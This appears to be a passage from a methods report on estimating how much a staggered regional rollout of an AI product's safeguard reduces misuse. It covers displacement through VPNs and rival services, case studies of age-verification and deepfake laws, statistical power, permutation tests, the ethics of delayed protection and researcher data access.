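Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) avoided both problems in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. The records show the minutes spent on each site and keep each device's home location even when its owner uses a VPN. Of every 100 hours that panel members had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, about 50 were on sites that ignored the laws. Of the other 50, about 30 continued through VPNs, 10 moved to noncompliant sites and 10 stopped.

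If every compliant site had blocked these states completely, logs based on internet addresses would have shown all 50 hours disappearing. But the sites would have lost only 20 hours, and total time on adult sites would have fallen by only 10 hours. A developer that measures harm by users' apparent location could exaggerate a safeguard's effect in the same way.

Brown and colleagues inferred the 30-hour figure because they could not see who was using a VPN. They counted all remaining time on compliant sites as evasion, including any time spent by people who had legally verified their age, though they argue such visits were rare. The panel also contains only adults and omits private browsing. Misusers of an AI product may behave differently, especially if no rival product is as good, so a developer should not use these proportions in its own estimate.

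### Deepfake forums after the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Displacement between websites is harder to establish when a law applies to a whole country. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime in the United States to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, passed the House of Representatives on April 28, 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after losing a service provider. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) studies the combined effect of these two events on 4chan and two other forums, which it calls Websites A and B to avoid publicizing them.

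The synthetic control for each section likely to contain deepfakes combines other pornographic sections of the same site to match that section's weekly posts before April 28. As in the Change.org study, the estimated effect is the gap between the section and its control after that date, here averaged over 23 weeks.

To see whether chance could produce such a gap, they repeated the analysis for each comparison section as if it had been the affected one, then ranked all the sections by how much worse the match became after April 28. On Website B, the AI-generated section ranked first of 51, which gives a placebo p-value of 1/51, or 0.020.

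| Section | Change in weekly posts | Placebo p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website B, AI-generated | +102.7 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17.0 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −64.8 | 0.167 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | +737.1 | 0.037 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294.2 | 0.100 |

The 4chan section also ranked first, but the test included only ten sections, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. 4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, which complicates the comparison.

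Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved activity to other sites. Their results are good evidence that posting did not collapse on these forums, but weaker evidence of displacement. On Website A, posts began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Users may have been anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one, or doing neither. On Website B, people choose their own tags, so some may have switched from "celebrities" to "AI-generated" for the same material. Posts can carry several tags, so subtracting one change from the other would not show how much of the shift was relabeling.

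AI-generated pornography may also have been growing faster than other genres for reasons unrelated to the law, such as better image models. Comparing it with older genres cannot reveal that trend, but a developer could detect a similar one in the regions that receive its safeguard late. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and the estimated increase on Website A alone was more than five times that rate. The posts may not be equivalent, and MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but migration by its former users is unlikely to account for the whole increase.

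The study also ended before the law was fully in force. Platforms' duty to remove images on request began only on May 19, 2026, as Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) note in *It Takes a Forum*.

### Detecting movement between regions

A developer can follow accounts whose apparent location changes after the launch and keep assigning their harm to their pre-launch region. Suppose existing accounts using VPNs caused both displaced events. Under this count, the early regions' rate falls from 40 to 33 and the late regions' rate rises from 30 to 31, so difference-in-differences gives −7 − 1 = −8, the correct effect on the product.

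If evaders opened new accounts abroad after the launch, a study limited to existing accounts would give an estimate of −10 and miss the displacement entirely. The developer can look for a surge of new accounts in late regions that match early-region users in language, time zone, payment details or device. Careful evaders will hide these signs, so the number of matching accounts is a minimum count of evaders' new accounts.

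Another check is to compare late regions that are easy to reach from the early ones with late regions that are hard to reach. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that the bias disappears if researchers separate out every comparison region that the treatment could have affected, provided the remaining regions follow parallel trends. Distance need not be geographic, so a late region might be "near" because it shares a language with an early region or hosts servers for popular VPNs.

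In the running example, suppose half the late regions' conversations are in places that are easy to reach. Harm rises by 5 in those places and by 1 in the rest. Comparing the early regions with the hard-to-reach late ones gives −9 − 1 = −10. Displacement into the easy-to-reach regions is 5 − 1 = 4 events. Because those regions have half the conversations, the average across all late regions is 2 events, as assumed at the start.

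Researchers have to decide which regions to treat as reachable by displaced misuse. Including too few leaves some bias, while including too many leaves few regions for comparison. Butts suggests using several bands of distance, which also shows how far the effect spreads. But a VPN can make every late region equally easy to reach. Harm would then rise by the same amount in all of them, and the check would not detect the increase.

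Developers can use forecasts to measure displacement that affects every late region. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* combines the usual comparison with a forecast of what would have happened without the treatment. If a model based only on earlier data predicted 31 events in the late regions and the developer observed 33, the difference would suggest that 2 events had moved there. However, the forecast cannot account for a new model or a new method of misuse, so a difference of 2 events could easily have another cause.

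With several waves, a region may be affected by other regions' launches both before and after its own. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (Tagawa, 2026) separates these effects by comparing regions with similar exposure to launches elsewhere. The method needs some regions that never adopt the treatment, which a worldwide rollout will not have. Launches elsewhere may affect even these regions. In Tagawa's study of American community health centres, some estimates suggest the centres reduced deaths in counties that never had one.

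The rollout can also change who is covered in other regions, for instance if people in a late region install the update because colleagues in an early region recommend it. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) derives a test for this. Without interference, one unit's instrument should not affect another unit's exposure, so coverage in the late regions should not jump when the early regions launch. Passing this test does little to rule out displacement, because misuse can move to a late region without changing coverage there.

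Misuse can also move in time. Suppose people in the early regions rush to make harmful requests before the launch, moving 4 per 100,000 conversations from the month after it to the month before. The early regions' rates become 44 before the launch and 27 after, instead of 40 and 31, and the estimate becomes −20 instead of −12. The developer can drop the weeks around the rollout and compare a period before the announcement with one after the effect of the rush has worn off. This will not remove lasting displacement. In the age-verification study by Brown and colleagues, the changes were still present in the second month.

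### What a developer's own logs cannot show

A developer can use its logs to detect some movement of misuse between regions, but not misuse that moves to another service. If someone stops making harmful requests, the logs look the same whether that person has given up or switched to one.

The developer can look for signs of displacement by testing whether visits to competing services, downloads of their apps or searches for their names rose more in early regions than in late ones. Browsing panels with fixed home locations are better for this than data that locate users by internet address. More visits to a rival do not necessarily mean more misuse, since ordinary users may switch too. Measuring displaced harm would require the rival's harm rates, ideally labelled the same way as the developer's.

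Some misuse leaves no record with any company. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that makes sexual images of real people. About three-quarters of members' requests for resources were about tools for generating images independently, often on a personal computer. Some experienced members moved to private groups on the encrypted messaging app Session, partly because they believed the law did not reach them there.

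The researchers also found that mentions of such tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, after the model-sharing site Civitai had removed models of real people in May. They suggest the rise may have been displacement. One user did complain of having to make private models since the ban. But the data begin on June 9, so they cannot show whether activity was higher than before the removal.

A developer can still calculate how much its conclusion depends on misuse it cannot observe. If half the misuse that left the product continued elsewhere, as half the hours lost by compliant adult sites did, the effect on harm in the world would be −4 rather than −8. If all of it continued, the effect would be zero, and if the tools users moved to made misuse easier or more severe, the safeguard could have increased harm. Without outside data, the developer can claim a reduction only on its own product.

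## Planning for few regions and rare harms

Harm can also fall in the early regions by chance, even with a huge number of conversations. People in the same region share its news, laws, school holidays and trends in misuse, so their harm rates tend to rise and fall together. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) point out in *Inference with few treated units* that difference-in-differences with one launch date and errors grouped by region is equivalent to comparing one number per region, its change in harm. A developer that divides the world into 12 regions therefore has 12 observations, even if they contain 100 million conversations.

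A rollout study may have too few harmful events to measure each region's harm rate, or too few regions to distinguish the safeguard's effect from ordinary fluctuations in those rates. Collecting more conversations solves only the first problem.

### How many conversations to label

The simplest calculation assumes that every conversation is independent and that regions have no shocks of their own. The study has four cells: the early and late regions, each before and after the launch. With the same number of labelled conversations in every cell:

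conversations per cell = (1.96 + 0.84)² × sum of the four harm rates ÷ (rollout effect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the study would detect a true effect of this size four times out of five. In the running example, the four rates add up to 134 per 100,000 (0.00134) and the rollout effect is −12 per 100,000 (0.00012). Each cell therefore needs about 730,000 conversations (2.9 million in total) and would contain roughly 220 to 290 harmful events.

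Smaller effects require far more data. Detecting an effect of −6 takes about 3.1 million conversations per cell. Classifier errors also increase the number of conversations needed. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and 10 false positives per 100,000, as in the earlier example, each cell needs about 1.1 million instead of 730,000.

One person can cause dozens of harmful events, however, so the events are not independent. In the Grok data, nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 cases (20%), an average of 34 each. One such user in a cell of 730,000 conversations would raise the cell's harm rate by 4.7 events per 100,000, more than a third of the effect the study is designed to detect.

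The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the required sample. When harm is rare and users act independently of each other, it is approximately:

design effect = sum of each user's squared number of events ÷ total number of events

If every misuser caused exactly five events, the design effect would be 5, and 500 events would carry as much information as 100 independent ones. Fontana and colleagues report that 669 users had one case each and that 170 repeat users, including the top nine, had the other 857. They do not publish each user's count, but even the most equal split consistent with these totals gives a design effect of 8.6. At that value, each cell would need about 6.3 million conversations.

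A developer should calculate the design effect from its own logs. The design effect is lower in a sparse random sample, which rarely includes the same person twice. People who misuse the product equally before and after the launch also largely cancel out of the comparison. Counting at most, say, five events per user lowers the design effect further. But a capped rate would not change if a user went from 30 events to 10, so the developer should also report the uncapped rate.

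### Why regional shocks remain

Suppose that, for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, the change in harm varies between regions with a standard deviation of 6 events per 100,000. With 4 early and 8 late regions, this variation alone gives the estimated effect a standard error of 6 × √(1/4 + 1/8) = 3.7 events per 100,000. The table adds the error from counting rare events but ignores repeat misusers.

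| Regions (early + late) | Conversations per cell | Error from rare events | Error from regional shocks | Total standard error | Power to detect −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 8 | 730,000 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 57% |
| 4 + 8 | 7.3 million | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 87% |
| 4 + 8 | 73 million | 0.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 90% |
| 8 + 16 | 7.3 million | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 98% |

The sample that seemed to give 80% power gives only 57% once there are region-specific shocks. Increasing the conversations per cell from 7.3 million to 73 million adds almost no power, but doubling the number of regions adds a lot. True power would be somewhat lower in all these cases, because the developer has to estimate the size of the shocks from the same few regions.

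The developer can use pre-rollout harm rates to estimate how large regional shocks are. It can pick several earlier dates on which nothing launched, calculate each region's change in harm around those dates, and see how much the changes vary. If the shocks are large, it can divide countries into provinces or cities to get more regions. But neighbouring provinces share many shocks, so 40 provinces may provide far less information than 40 independent regions. Misuse also moves more easily between provinces than between countries.

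The size of the first wave also affects precision. With the same shocks and 12 regions, the standard error from shocks is 3.5 if six regions go first, 3.7 if four do and 6.3 if only one does. A developer that wants a cautious start therefore loses little precision by launching in four regions instead of six, but launching in only one nearly doubles this standard error.

### Standard errors that are too small

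Researchers usually allow for shared shocks by clustering their standard errors by region, but this method needs many treated and many untreated regions. Alvarez and colleagues simulated comparisons between 100 untreated units and a few treated ones when the treatment had no effect. A test at the 5% level should find a false effect 5% of the time. It did so 15% of the time with five treated units, 16% with four, 35% with two and 84% with one. A regression fits a single treated unit perfectly, which leaves no error for estimating how much such a unit normally varies. The simulation was a favourable case, because the errors were normally distributed and had the same variance in both groups.

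The same problem arises with only one comparison region, as in the main analysis of the Change.org study, where Australia was the only country without access. Randomizing the rollout order does not solve it. Athey and Imbens show that the usual clustered variance is conservative when adoption dates are random, but Alvarez and colleagues caution that tests based on such results still rely on having many treated and untreated units.

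The wild cluster bootstrap is a common alternative. It assumes the safeguard has no effect, flips the sign of all the errors in randomly chosen regions, and estimates the effect again. Repeating this many times shows how large an estimate regional shocks alone could produce.

The bootstrap works poorly with few early regions because there are too few sign patterns. Alvarez and colleagues show that when late regions are numerous, a standard version of the bootstrap is equivalent to flipping signs among the early regions only. Four early regions have 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and each pattern is exactly as extreme as the one with every sign reversed, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/16 = 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six early regions. The equivalence is only approximate with eight late regions, but this limit on the p-value is still a good reason not to rely on the bootstrap alone.

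### Permutation tests

A permutation test compares the actual estimate with the estimates from every other possible choice of early regions. There are 495 ways to choose 4 regions out of 12. The developer calculates the rollout effect for each choice, as if those regions had received the safeguard first. If 9 of the 495 choices, including the actual one, give a fall in the harm rate at least as large as the actual estimate, the one-sided p-value is 9/495 = 0.018.

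| Early regions out of 12 | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value, permutation test | Smallest two-sided p-value, flipping early regions' signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.015 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 495 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.001 | 0.031 |

If only one region goes first, even the most extreme result possible cannot reach the 5% level in either test.

If the developer chose the early regions by lot, the permutation test is exact for any number of regions. Otherwise, the test assumes that early and late regions have similar shocks, which is false if, for example, the developer starts with small markets, whose harm rates fluctuate more. A random draw may also happen to select four small regions. In that case, Alvarez and colleagues favour comparing the result only with other draws that have the same imbalance, although this leaves fewer draws.

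The test's null hypothesis is that the safeguard did not change harm in any region. If the safeguard reduced harm in some regions and increased it equally in others, the average effect would be zero, but the test could reject too often. Dividing each estimate by its own standard error before comparing the estimates reduces this problem when there are many regions.

None of these methods suits a rollout in which only one region's timing differs, as the EU's did for ChatGPT's age prediction. Researchers can instead compare how much the gap between that region and the rest changed at launch with how much it changed in earlier periods. With 19 earlier months and one month after the launch, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. This method works even if some regions are more volatile than others, but it assumes that the gap would have kept fluctuating as before, which is a strong assumption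 for a product that changes every few months.

Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting p-values from every method whose assumptions are plausible. Relying on the largest p-value is safe if at least one of the methods is valid. Researchers should leave out methods that can never reject the null hypothesis, such as sign flips with four early regions, because including them would keep the largest p-value above the significance threshold however large the effect.

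### When the rollout barely changes exposure

A small first stage makes the estimate of the exposure effect unreliable, even if the estimate of the rollout effect is precise. When the true change in coverage is close to zero, small errors in measuring it can change the ratio a lot. According to Imbens, the usual confidence intervals then contain the true effect much less often than they should.

The F statistic measures this risk. With a single instrument, F is the first-stage estimate divided by its standard error, with the result squared. If the first stage is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.05, F is 12² = 144. If an optional safeguard raises coverage by only 10 percentage points with the same standard error, F is 2² = 4.

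Many researchers treat an F above 10 as safe, but Lal and colleagues prefer the tF correction, which widens the confidence interval gradually as F falls. They also recommend calculating F with standard errors that allow for clustering. In a regional rollout, however, these standard errors are too small. In the simulation with four treated units, the true variance was on average 1.41 times the estimated variance, which would inflate F by about 40%.

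A single region can also account for much of the first stage. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) cites a review by Young of 1,359 instrumental-variable regressions in economics. In the average paper, removing one cluster or observation could lower the first-stage F by 28% and make 38% of significant results insignificant. A developer should therefore repeat its analysis, leaving out each region in turn.

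Anderson-Rubin confidence sets avoid the unstable division. For each candidate exposure effect b, the researcher tests whether this quantity is zero:

rollout effect − b × first stage

If b is correct and the exclusion restriction holds, coverage accounts for the whole rollout effect. The confidence set contains every value of b that the test does not reject. The table compares two invented rollouts, assuming that the errors in the rollout effect and the first stage are unrelated.

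| | Strong first stage | Weak first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout effect (standard error) | −12 (3) | −3 (1) |
| First stage (standard error) | 0.60 (0.05) | 0.10 (0.05) |
| F statistic | 144 | 4 |
| Exposure effect | −20 | −30 |
| Usual 95% interval | −30 to −10 | −65 to +5 |
| Anderson-Rubin 95% set | −31 to −10 | about −1,500 to −9 |

The two methods agree when the first stage is strong. When it is weak, the usual interval includes zero even though the rollout effect is three standard errors from zero. The Anderson-Rubin set excludes zero but places almost no limit on the size of the effect. The developer can therefore conclude that the rollout reduced harm, but not by how much per covered conversation. If the first-stage F-statistic fell below about 3.8, the set would be unbounded.

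The Anderson-Rubin test of b = 0 is a test of the rollout effect. According to *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021), it is hard to imagine a convincing case for a significant exposure effect when the rollout effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Readers can check this only if the developer reports both effects.

If the rollout order is random, researchers can combine this method with the permutation test. For each candidate b, they subtract b times each region's change in coverage from its change in harm, then compare the result across all 495 possible draws. The values of b that the test does not reject form an exact confidence set, no matter how few regions there are or how weak the first stage is. This approach assumes that the safeguard has the same effect per newly covered conversation in every region.

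### Drawing the order of the waves

Drawing the order of regions at random takes little work if the developer already plans a staggered rollout. Athey and Imbens distinguish assumptions that a developer can guarantee by design from those it cannot. A lottery guarantees that the launch dates are random, but it cannot rule out that people react to a launch in advance or that harm depends on how long a region has had the safeguard.

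Medical researchers call this kind of study a stepped-wedge trial. *Research objectives and general considerations for pragmatic clinical trials of pain treatments* describes a design in which all groups start without the treatment, then switch to it one after another in random order until everyone has it. *Shared Decision-Making Training for Home Care Teams to Engage Frail Older Adults* reports one such trial in Quebec, which assigned health centres to one of four starting times and collected data in five periods. The researchers chose this design partly because centres are easier to recruit if all of them eventually get the training. The design can also detect smaller effects than an ordinary trial of groups when the groups differ greatly, because each group provides data both with and without the treatment.

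Twelve regions in three waves of four can launch in 34,650 orders, so a permutation test has plenty of alternatives to compare with the actual order. But more waves make the study longer. *The effect of work-based mentoring on patient outcome in musculoskeletal physiotherapy*, the protocol of another such trial, lists a longer duration and the risk of contamination among the design's drawbacks. For a safeguard, a longer study gives misusers more time to move to regions that don't have it yet, and the developer more time to change the product.

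With so few regions, a simple random draw can easily put the largest markets in the same wave. The developer can instead form six pairs of similar regions and toss a coin within each pair. This reduces the number of possible draws from 924 to 2⁶ = 64. The permutation test must use only those 64, so its smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016. The better balance between waves usually justifies having fewer draws if a region's size or past harm predicts how its harm will change.

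Pairs also suit the bootstrap methods better. Wang and Zhang prove that a bootstrap version of the Anderson-Rubin test remains approximately valid with few clusters and a weak instrument. Alvarez and colleagues note that the theory behind this test does not apply directly to difference-in-differences when each region is its own cluster. If each cluster is a pair, it contains its own comparison between an early and a late region.

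### A more precise estimate under random timing

Roth and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, show that random timing permits more precise estimates than difference-in-differences. With one launch date, they consider estimates of the form:

rollout effect = difference after the launch − β × difference before the launch

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1. In the running example, the early regions' harm rate was 10 higher than the late regions' before the launch and 2 lower after it, so the estimate is −2 − 10β. If the developer chose the early regions at random, the gap of 10 arose by chance, and any fixed β gives an estimate that is correct on average. The β that gives the most precise estimate depends on how well a region's past harm predicts its later harm. If harm varies equally between regions in both periods and the correlation between the periods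 is 0.5, the best β is 0.5, and difference-in-differences has a third more variance than the estimate with that β. With a correlation of 0.9, it has only 5% more than the best estimate.

Roth and Sant'Anna apply a version of the method for several launch dates to a randomized rollout of police training in Chicago. Their standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from a standard difference-in-differences method. They could rule out a fall in complaints of more than 13%, while the earlier analysis could rule out only falls of more than 33%.

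That study covered nearly all of the city's police officers, and a developer with 12 regions has far less data from which to estimate β. The developer can estimate β from pairs of earlier months and fix it before the draw. This removes the temptation to choose β after seeing the results, when each value between 0 and 1 would give a different answer between −2 and −12. The R package staggered estimates the weights automatically, and the method also works with a permutation test.

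### What to fix before the launch

The developer should avoid updating the model, changing policies or adding moderators near the rollout dates. An update that cannot be delayed should reach every region on the same day. If it has to be staggered too, the developer can draw a separate random order for it, so that regions that get the safeguard early are no more likely than other regions to get the update early.

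Before drawing the rollout order, the developer should write down the main outcome, the denominator, the weeks it will compare, the scale on which it will measure the effect and the test it will use. Otherwise it could later choose whichever category of harm happened to fall as the main outcome. It should also specify how large a pre-rollout difference would lead it to abandon or correct the estimate.

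*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter significance level of 0.5% for novel causal claims. Under the simple calculation above, this raises the required number of conversations by about 70%. With 4 early regions out of 12, only the two most extreme of the 495 possible results would be significant in a one-sided test. Few regional rollouts will meet that standard, but a developer still has to decide whether to launch in the remaining regions. An estimate with a valid confidence interval is more useful for that decision than a finding of "not significant".

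### Randomizing users instead of regions

If the developer can switch the safeguard on for individual users, it can randomize millions of users instead of 12 regions. Users with and without the safeguard then live in the same regions and experience the same shocks. In the running example, a trial in the early regions would compare a harm rate of 43 with one of 31, which requires about 400,000 conversations in each of two groups instead of 730,000 in each of four cells. The design effect from repeat misusers still applies.

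Randomizing accounts rather than regions is the better design when a safeguard affects only the people it covers, such as a classifier that quietly changes some answers. It works less well when people can switch groups or affect each other. A blocked user can open new accounts until one lands in the group without the safeguard, which is easier than pretending to be in another country to avoid a regional safeguard. Users may also share ways around the safeguard, and news of it may deter people in both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to how participants influence one another.

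Regional randomization is better when the developer wants to know what a public launch will do, including deterrence and the spread of evasion methods. It may also be the only option when a safeguard depends on local law or a regional moderation team. The developer can combine regional and user-level randomization by randomly choosing some regions, giving the safeguard to a random half of the users there, and leaving it off in the other regions. The difference in harm between users with and without the safeguard in the same region then shows the direct effect of getting it. If harm among users without the safeguard also differs between the two kinds of region, the safeguard affects people it does not cover.

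### The ethics of delaying protection

A staggered rollout leaves some people without a safeguard that the developer already has. Suppose eight late regions have a million conversations each per week and wait 12 weeks for the safeguard. If it would have prevented 12 harmful events per 100,000 conversations, the delay allows about 11,500 such events. Many of the victims may not use the product, as when someone makes a sexualized image of a stranger, so they cannot consent to the study.

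*Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials* reports that 13 of 31 articles about such trials published between 2010 and 2014 justified the design on the grounds that researchers already believed the treatment worked and everyone would eventually get it. The paper argues that if withholding an effective treatment is wrong, withholding it temporarily also needs a justification. It adds that some individuals never benefit because they leave before their group's turn. Similarly, a staggered safeguard rollout doesn't help people who are harmed before the safeguard reaches their region.

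*Outcomes of Implementing in the Real World the Women's Health CoOp Intervention*, which reports a trial in Cape Town, takes the opposite view, that the design overcomes both the ethical problem of denying a control group a treatment with proven benefits and the practical problem of starting in many places at once. The practical argument is stronger. If a developer can launch in only four regions a month, because it has to translate the safeguard or train moderators, some regions have to wait whether or not anyone studies the rollout. Choosing the order by lottery is then at least as fair as starting with the most profitable markets, though perhaps not as fair as starting where harm is greatest.

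A second argument for delay is that the safeguard may not work, or may do more harm than good by refusing legitimate requests. According to the physiotherapy protocol, a weakness of stepped-wedge trials is that every group gets the treatment before anyone has shown that it works. Launching a safeguard everywhere at once makes this weakness worse, and it also removes the comparison between regions that could show the safeguard to be ineffective or harmful.

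These arguments justify a short delay for a safeguard whose benefits are uncertain or whose launch takes time anyway, but they don't justify withholding a ready and probably effective block on child sexual abuse material to get a better estimate. For such harms, the developer can launch the safeguard everywhere and randomize a choice it has no strong view on, such as which of two equally strict warnings to show.

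The developer should also decide in advance when it would end the late regions' wait early, for instance if harm surges there or the safeguard has a very large benefit in the first wave. Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, so the plan has to set a stricter threshold for each check. The regions that wait should not always be the poorer ones. Joag, Ambrosio and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, warn that such trials may raise specific ethical issues in low-resource settings. Three outside or institutional bodies approved the Cape Town trial, and a developer could likewise ask an independent board to review its rollout plan.

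### Access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can rarely run these analyses because developers don't publish harm rates or coverage by region. Fontana and colleagues could build their own sample only because Grok replies publicly on X, whereas ChatGPT conversations are private.

This may change because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation gives researchers two routes to data from January 2027.

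Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can request data to study the risks OpenAI must assess, including those to minors, and to judge whether its countermeasures are adequate. A study of whether age prediction reduces harm to minors seems to fit well. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch already uses this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Article 40(12) gives researchers who have not been vetted, including those at nonprofits, a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This data is unlikely to help with a rollout study because it would not include private conversations or records of who was covered.

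The first route may cover only part of ChatGPT. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they leave open whether the Commission will accept this. A rollout study also needs a comparison group. OpenAI's January launch of age prediction excluded the whole EU, so researchers would need harm rates from Britain or another early region, which a European right of access may not cover. The access rules would be more useful for a safeguard that reached some member states before others.

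Researchers could make such a request easier to grant by asking for totals instead of individual conversations. For most of the analysis, they need only a table with one row per region and week, showing the number of conversations, the number of harmful events, the share covered by the safeguard and the model version. If the table also included the sum of users' squared event counts, they could calculate the design effect without seeing any individual's record. They would still need the classifier's error rates in each region before and after the launch, estimated from a human-labelled sample. The request should cover at least several months before the launch, and OpenAI can supply those figures only if it kept the logs.
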